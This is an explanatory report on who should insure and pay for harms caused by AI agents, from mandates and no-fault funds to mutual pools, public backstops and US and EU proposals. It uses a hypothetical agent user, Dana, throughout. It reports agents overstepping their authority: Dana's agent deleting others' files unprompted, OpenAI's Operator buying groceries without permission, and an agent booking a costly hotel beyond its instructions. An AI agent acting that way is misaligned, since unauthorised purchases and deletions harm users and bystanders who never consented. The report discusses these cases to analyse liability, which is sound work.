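The company that buys the insurance doesn't have to be the one at fault. *Acting with AI* separates who pays from who is responsible and why. Ride-hailing laws similarly required cover without first deciding whether drivers were employees. Who pays and who is responsible are both open questions for AI. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the Trump administration's reliance on legal liability to lead to conflicts over who pays.

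**Model developers** are few and mostly large, and some already have relevant insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a developer's technology E&O policy might cover lawsuits over a negligently built agent, and its general liability policy might cover injuries caused by an agent built into a physical product. But Dana's agent isn't part of a physical product, and insurers can now attach AI exclusions to such policies. A developer that sells its model through other companies may not know that Dana has a lamp shop.

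Agent providers resemble Uber most closely, because they have the customer's account, permissions and payment details. They may also be able to tell when a customer's use changes. Trout and colleagues suggest that providers' anonymised data could show when a business's agent moves from customer support into financial advice. The same method might show when Dana's household agent starts selling lamps, and the provider could then offer business cover.

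*The Wasted Insurance Opportunity in AI Subscriptions*, by the underwriting consultant Manjunath Krishna in Insurance Thought Leadership, comes close to proposing this. People could add insurance when they subscribe to an AI product, and the platform would supply information about usage, connected services and how much the agent can do alone. The insurance would cost $10 to $15 a month, so Dana would pay up to $180 a year. The cover would include professional mistakes, privacy and intellectual property, but not bodily injury, so it might not help her burned customer. Because the cover would be optional, adverse selection could push up its price.

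*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and expects companies to sell agents with insurance included, citing ElevenLabs' insured voice agent as an early example. It also argues that traditional insurers can't assess agents properly without data from the model, and that this gives providers a strong position in any partnership.

**Employers** are the natural buyers of insurance for Harm C, since Dana was doing their work, but they can't sensibly insure her lamps or her argument with a contractor. The Star mentions a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead. Agents that an employer doesn't know about are a bigger problem. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) warns that insurers refuse to pay for leaks through unapproved tools, which they treat as gross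 negligence or a failure to maintain promised controls.

**Payment companies** already reverse mistaken card charges and investigate fraud, so they would be useful when an agent buys from a fake shop. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers*, that loss doesn't clearly fall under liability, cyber or fraud cover. However, none of Dana's $385,000 in losses came from a bad payment.

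Of these companies, the agent provider could cover the most. It is the only one that deals directly with Dana in all three of her roles, and it can stop an agent that keeps causing claims. A law aimed at providers would still leave out anyone who runs OpenClaw at home.

### Ride-hailing or self-driving cars?

The strongest argument for the ride-hailing comparison is that it shows how to protect victims while insurers still disagree. If one insurer must pay first, an injured person doesn't have to wait for two insurers to agree on how to classify the activity. Legislators required insurance even though Uber's 2014 terms, as quoted by the NAIC, left users with "the entire risk arising out of your use of the services." AI companies' limits on their own liability needn't prevent similar requirements.

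In ride-hailing, a driver was always at the wheel and a careless person usually caused the crash, so only the choice of insurer was in doubt. An agent may cause harm even when its user was not careless, as may be true of Dana, so agents need more than a clearer line between personal and commercial use. Weil and colleagues point out that a Waymo taxi needs no licensed driver, and they expect liability and insurance for self-driving cars to move from drivers to manufacturers. Dana's position becomes more like a Waymo passenger's as the agent does more without instructions.

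A proposal for self-driving cars by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin could avoid some of the sorting. Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a plan in which manufacturers would pay federal fees, eventually based on how often their cars crash, and the money would reimburse personal auto insurers for claims. Under a similar plan for agents, Dana's homeowners insurer could pay a victim and recover the money from a fund financed by AI companies. This would work only if the law also stopped the insurer from using its business exclusion and required coverage for harms such as deleted files.

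The two precedents suit different parts of Dana's case. Harms A and C came from work she had given the agent, so insurance that follows the commercial task, as in ride-hailing, makes sense. Harm D looks more like an accident in a self-driving car, because the agent acted without Dana asking for anything. She needs neither model for Harm B if her home insurance covers defamation and doesn't exclude what an agent writes.

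## Should the law require insurance for AI agents, or limit what insurers may exclude?

People harmed by an AI agent can't collect from a fund or an insurer unless someone has paid into the fund or bought a policy. Legislators could require insurance for AI agents, as they do for cars, or leave it voluntary and restrict what insurers may exclude. A mandate would mainly protect people whose losses the user can't afford to pay, while limits on exclusions would help only if the user had already bought a policy.

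### Why make insurance compulsory?

In 1927, Massachusetts became the first state to require car insurance, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. The usual reason, according to Weil and colleagues, is that many drivers couldn't otherwise pay even modest damages. The same is true of many people who use AI agents. If Dana had $20,000 in savings and no insurance for her lamp business, her customer could win an $80,000 judgment and collect only a quarter of it.

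People with few assets also have less reason to be careful. If a small business's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm, for which the owner would be liable, the expected harm is $5,000 a year. But if the owner has only $50,000 that a court could take, the owner's expected loss is $500 a year.

Now suppose the law requires a minimum coverage limit of $300,000. A fair premium, one that covers only expected claims, would be $3,000 a year.

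| | Owner's average yearly cost | Victims' average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $500 | $4,500 |
| $300,000 minimum limit | $3,500 | $1,500 |

Victims still bear $1,500 because the policy and the owner's savings together fall $150,000 short of the full loss.

The premium also affects whether the owner uses the agent at all. If the agent earns the business $2,000 a year, an uninsured owner profits from using it, even though it causes $5,000 of expected harm. If using it cost the owner $3,500, the owner would stop.

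### Can insurers reward careful users?

The owner could also pay someone to check the agent's riskier messages. If this costs $1,200 a year and halves the chance of harm, it is well worth doing, because it prevents $2,500 of expected harm. The table shows how much of that $2,500 the owner would save, and includes a wealthier owner with $400,000 for comparison.

| | Saving for owner with $50,000 | Saving for owner with $400,000 |
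|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $250 | $2,000 |
| Insurance at a fixed price | $250 | $1,000 |
| Insurance that costs less with checks | $1,750 | $2,500 |

An owner gains from the checks only if they save more than $1,200. If the premium is fixed, compulsory insurance doesn't make the poorer owner more careful, and it gives the wealthier owner a reason to drop checks that were worth buying without insurance. If the insurer can see the checks and lowers the premium, both owners gain by paying for them.

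At present, insurers usually can't see such precautions. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association in which generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. Two of these concern how often losses happen and how large they could be. AI fails the third because insurers know too little about how their customers use it, which CSIS considers the most basic problem. Zhu proposes that insurers ask what authority a user has given an agent, which systems it can change and which actions need approval. A household's answers could be out of date within a week if someone taps "always allow".

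CSIS recommends licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows the state to license up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored CSIS's research. An insurer could learn a good deal from verification about an agent as its maker ships it, but much less about what Dana has connected it to.

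### Objections to a mandate

Requiring people to buy insurance for AI agents would amount to banning the agents if insurers kept refusing to sell it. For car insurance, states have assigned-risk plans, which make insurers share the drivers that none of them would choose to cover. A similar plan for agents would force insurers to cover risks they can't yet price, and other customers would probably pay for the insurers' mistakes.

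This danger may be temporary. CSIS reports that in May 2026 two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, called the worries about insuring AI overblown. They argue that insurers already pay some AI claims under ordinary policies and that a specialised market should grow, as it did for cyber insurance. If they are right, a mandate would be easier to introduce in a few years. The main reason for a mandate would remain, though, because even a healthy voluntary market doesn't help people harmed by someone who chose not to buy insurance.

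Legislators would also have to choose a minimum limit without good data, as they have before. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they could pay $5 million, and the limits for ride-hailing drivers waiting for a request came out of bargaining between companies and insurers. For agents, which harms the insurance must cover may matter more than the limit. The table applies four possible minimums to Dana's $385,000 of losses. It assumes that she is liable for all of them, that each harm is a separate incident, and that deleted files aren't property damage.

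| Minimum for each incident | A: burns | B: false accusation | C: leaked files | D: deleted files | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, injury and property damage only | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $335,000 |
| $300,000, injury and property damage only | $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $305,000 |
| $50,000, all four kinds of harm | $50,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 | $230,000 |
| $300,000, all four kinds of harm | $80,000 | $40,000 | $250,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

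If the law copies car insurance and covers only injury and property damage, victims receive just $30,000 more when the limit rises from $50,000 to $300,000. They receive $105,000 more if the law keeps the $50,000 limit but covers all four kinds of harm.

A mandate could also price out people who use agents lightly. If a household has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm, a fair premium for a $300,000 limit is $30 a year. If issuing and servicing the policy costs another $60, the household pays $90, mostly for administration. Some people would go uninsured instead. The Insurance Research Council estimates that roughly one US driver in seven is uninsured, even though cars have number plates and police can ask for proof of insurance. An uninsured agent running on someone's laptop would be much harder to find.

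Finally, an insurance mandate for agents would need to come with a liability rule, because it does little for victims until the law settles who is liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. If a court decided that neither Dana nor the agent's maker was liable for the deleted files, compulsory liability insurance would pay for the lawyers but would not compensate the files' owners.

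### Should users or providers have to buy it?

Requiring users to carry insurance would resemble compulsory car insurance. Users decide what the agent can access, so premiums based on those permissions could discourage risky ones. Requiring providers to carry it would be easier to enforce, because there are far fewer of them, and households would not each need a separate policy. A provider with a million subscribers, each with the 1-in-10,000 risk above, could expect about 100 claims a year. At $300,000 each, the claims would cost $30 million, or $30 per subscriber.

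However, everyone would pay that $30, including people who use the agent only to plan meals, so cautious households would subsidise businesses like Dana's. The provider could avoid this by charging more for riskier permissions, such as selling goods or sending messages without approval.

Weil and colleagues think that mandatory insurance is hard to justify for large makers of self-driving cars, which can pay for accidents themselves. They consider the case much stronger for developers and providers of AI agents, whose liabilities vary more and could include disasters that even a rich company could not pay for. One author has separately proposed compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI systems, especially agents. Several of the others work for the Japanese insurance group Aioi Nissay Dowa, which sells AI cover and would benefit from greater demand.

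Their argument is mostly about very large losses. A big provider could easily pay Dana's lamp customer without insurance, so a law aimed at claims of that size could accept proof of funds instead, though a small startup might not have the money.

### Paying the victim first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a car's insurer to compensate the victim if the car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. If the owner failed to install a critical software update, the insurer may be able to refuse the owner's claim, but it still has to pay an injured stranger.

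Under a similar law for agents, Dana's insurer would pay her customer $80,000 and then decide whether to try to recover the money from the agent's maker. The $360 cap in the maker's contract with Dana wouldn't apply, because under the British rule the insurer takes over the customer's claim. An insurer is also better able than the customer to investigate a language model.

The British rule works partly because cars already need insurance and investigators can usually establish whether a car was driving itself. With an agent, they might have to work out whether Dana edited a message before it went out. The British law also covers only injury and property damage, so a direct copy would leave victims of harms B, C and D without payment. And if the insurer can't prove that the maker or anyone else was liable, it bears the loss and will eventually raise premiums.

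Some users would still have no insurance. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers. A similar body could pay people harmed by an open-source agent that has no provider.

### Compensation without fault

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three policies. The "stick" is ordinary liability. The "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits. The "net" is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault.

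One of Haykel's examples shows why fault can be a poor test. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs for the *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler without his permission. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases, but it failed. Haykel concludes that agents may cause harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent. Fowler would have had little reason to sue over $31, but a fund could have repaid him.

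A fund could also compensate the owners of the deleted files in Harm D whether Dana's agent was acting for her household or her business. But Weil and colleagues warn that no-fault insurance gives people less reason to prevent injuries. The fund could reduce this problem by charging providers more when their agents cause more claims, but it would then have to decide which provider's agent caused each loss. It would also need a way to reject false claims, since people could easily delete their own files and blame an agent.

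### Mutual pools

Companies could also insure one another. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes pools modelled on shipowners' clubs, which began in 1855 when ordinary insurers wouldn't cover new liabilities for injured crew and damaged property. Twelve of these clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They inspect ships, help members prevent accidents, and can refuse cover to those that ignore safety rules.

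Afroze's first pools would be for finance, healthcare and human resources. AI vendors and the organisations using their systems would have to join if they exceeded certain thresholds, such as 10,000 AI employment decisions a year. A victim would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would recover money from any member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a loss. The pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and outside reinsurers would cover anything above that.

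On those terms, one pool would pay $50 million of a $700 million loss, all the pools together would share another $450 million, and reinsurers would pay $200 million. This protects a single pool from ruin, but sharing works best when the pools have losses at different times. Ships rarely sink for the same reason on the same day, whereas one faulty model update could cause losses in every pool at once.

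The proposal also leaves out households, and Dana's lamp business would be far below any such threshold. A pool of agent providers would suit her better. It could pay her customer and then charge more to providers with poor safety records. But only a few companies make popular agents, and they may not want rivals examining their failures.

### Public backstops

Governments sometimes agree to pay for disasters too large for private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators buy private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after a serious accident, and the federal government provides a backstop beyond both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI but wait for better data before putting it into effect.

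CSIS describes one rough proposal from an industry coalition that includes AIUC, Aon and QBE. Private insurers would cover about $500 million of losses, an industry pool would cover an amount in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. If the pool held $20 billion, a $30 billion disaster would cost private insurers $500 million, the pool $20 billion and the government $9.5 billion. The coalition prefers this structure to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which it considers a subsidy that has encouraged risk-taking. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer for the leading model developers, and catastrophe bonds.

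According to CSIS, China's government is building a national risk reserve with state-controlled insurers and provincial pilots, to make businesses more willing to adopt AI.

Insurers' fear of a single failure that affects thousands of customers is one of the better reasons for the current exclusions, and public backstops could reduce that fear. But a backstop wouldn't pay for one customer's burns, so people like Dana would get nothing from it if insurers kept their exclusions.

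### Europe's proposed mandate

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules close to the design described above, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Both the person or company using the system and the company providing continuing technical support could count as operators. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Operators of other AI systems, which might well have included household agents, would have been liable only if they were at fault and would not have had to buy insurance.

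The AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove what caused their harm, but it did not require insurance. The Commission left that question to a later review, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be strictly liable if a defective agent injures someone. They don't require the manufacturer to have insurance.

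The rules also cover destroyed or corrupted data, which makes them more generous than most American liability policies. But they exclude data used for professional purposes, even if people also use it privately. If Dana's agent had deleted files in the EU, her friends might be able to claim for their holiday photos but not for a spreadsheet they used both at home and at work. The rules exclude physical property only if people use it exclusively for work, so a laptop used for both would qualify. Europe has made it easier to hold manufacturers liable, but whether victims get paid for lost data can still depend on whether they also used it for work.

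### What Congress and the states have proposed

In the United States, the recent debate has been mostly about who should be liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks support the Trump administration's reliance on existing liability law, Eastland reports. Several members of Congress want to change that law:

- Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
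- Senators Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill would apply to the operators of agents as well as developers, and includes criminal liability, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Senator Blackburn's discussion draft would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

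Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act is closest to Dana's situation because it concerns agents that consumers use for shopping, messages and account settings. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, keep auditable records and take reasonable care. In its summary, the firm mentions no insurance requirement and notes that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority, for example by treating "book a good hotel in New York" as permission to book a very expensive one.

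The registration system could still make a later insurance mandate much easier to enforce, because the commission would have a list of providers and could remove any that were uninsured. A mandate enforced this way wouldn't cover agents that people run themselves, since the bill assumes that consumers get their agents from a provider.

State proposals differ even more. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some that would make developers and deployers jointly liable and others that would protect companies that follow approved practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms if they published safety documents and did not act intentionally or recklessly. Under an Ohio bill, a company would be presumed not liable if a licensed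 organisation had verified its system against the relevant risk. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier.

These protections could undermine compulsory liability insurance. If Dana's agent were verified under a law like Ohio's, its maker and the maker's insurer would probably owe the burned customer nothing. The customer could still sue Dana, who has much less money. If a state offering immunity in return for better safety practices also wanted victims to be paid, it would need to create a no-fault fund or require users to carry insurance.

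### Should regulators refuse broad exclusions?

A state could help Dana's customer without requiring anyone to buy insurance. Regulators in many states can already reject policy wording they consider unfair or misleading. CSIS wants the NAIC to set up a working group and recommend how broad AI exclusions should be. It suggests the group consider exceptions for bodily injury, privacy breaches and employment discrimination. CSIS wants the recommendation soon because Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering new exclusions specifically for AI agents.

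An exception for bodily injury is the easiest to defend. Policies with ISO's broad general liability exclusion would then have to pay for the lamp customer's $80,000 of burns, as policies with the narrower one already do. If one small shop in 1,000 had such a claim each year, the cover would add $80 to the average premium. The true rate could be much higher, but insurers can raise premiums to match it, while a burned customer can do nothing about the exclusion.

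If regulators refused every exclusion, some insurers might turn away any business that uses an agent, as Verisk's Joe Lam has warned. Others might move those customers to surplus lines policies, whose wording generally doesn't need state approval. A narrower rule could allow only exclusions for widespread events, like the one Chubb has tried, but regulators would need to define such events carefully enough to keep single accidents covered.

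### Telling customers what they have lost

Lawmakers could instead let insurers exclude AI but require them to tell customers clearly. CSIS proposes a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy expressly covers AI, excludes it or is silent on it. The industry coalition supports the same idea, which follows what Lloyd's did for cyber losses. Zhu also wants express wording to replace silent cover.

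CSIS illustrates the danger of silence in insurance policies with a February 2026 ruling. A Delaware judge decided that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The claims weren't about AI agents, but the ruling shows that even a large company with expert advisers can misjudge its cover.

A good notice would describe the excluded harm instead of only citing the new form, CG 40 47. If Dana read "We will no longer pay if advice written by your AI agent injures a customer," she would have a reason to look for other cover. The notice wouldn't help her customer if she ignored it or couldn't find an insurer.

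Forcing insurers to declare whether homeowners policies cover AI agents could do some harm. Most of these policies don't mention AI, which currently helps a household after an accident such as the dog bite. An insurer that had to choose might exclude agents, even though it had never refused such a claim. Regulators could avoid this by applying the deadline to business policies first, or by letting homeowners insurers exclude AI only if they show evidence of unusual losses.

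### A required offer of cover

Regulators could also let insurers exclude AI injuries only if they offered to sell the cover back for an extra premium. Similarly, the federal terrorism insurance programme requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, though most customers may decline it. Requiring such an offer for AI isn't among CSIS's four recommendations and doesn't appear to have a prominent sponsor.

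Requiring insurers to offer one kind of cover can lead them to sell less of another, as happened in California. The state requires home insurers to offer earthquake cover. The 1994 Northridge earthquake caused far larger losses than insurers had expected. Insurers with most of the market then stopped or restricted sales of new homeowners policies, because they had to offer earthquake cover with each one. The state then created the California Earthquake Authority to provide earthquake cover, but most homeowners still don't buy it.

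AI exclusions could produce the same two problems. Insurers might leave the market if one model failure could affect all their customers, and many people would decline coverage they didn't think they needed. Requiring insurers to offer coverage would be safer if the required limit were modest. An insurer that had to offer 5,000 shops only $100,000 each for injuries caused by agents could lose at most $500 million, compared with $5 billion at the $1 million limit common in general liability policies. The lower limit would still be enough for Dana's customer.

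### Sharing claims data

Sharing data has the widest support. CSIS and the industry coalition both want a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who criticise relying on insurers to regulate AI, want regulators to require standardised reports. The Brussels think tank Bruegel has proposed a public EU register. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

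The model for the voluntary database is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses. They do so because the system removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. CSIS would also require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

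CSIS argues that reports of AI failures are mostly safer to share than reports of software vulnerabilities, because attackers learn nothing useful from an invented medical code. This is true of ordinary mistakes, but a detailed report of a prompt injection could show attackers which hidden instructions work, so the database would need to delay or withhold some details.

Insurers also couldn't set prices from incident reports alone. If agents burned 100 people last year, an insurer needs to know whether they had handled one million conversations or one billion, and how much each injury cost. Insurers have the claims figures and providers have the usage figures, so a useful database would have to combine them. It would also have to record whether each agent was working for a household, a side business or an employer, which insurers can't yet price separately. Households are unlikely to file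 reports themselves, so most of the information about agents like Dana's would have to come from the companies that sell them.
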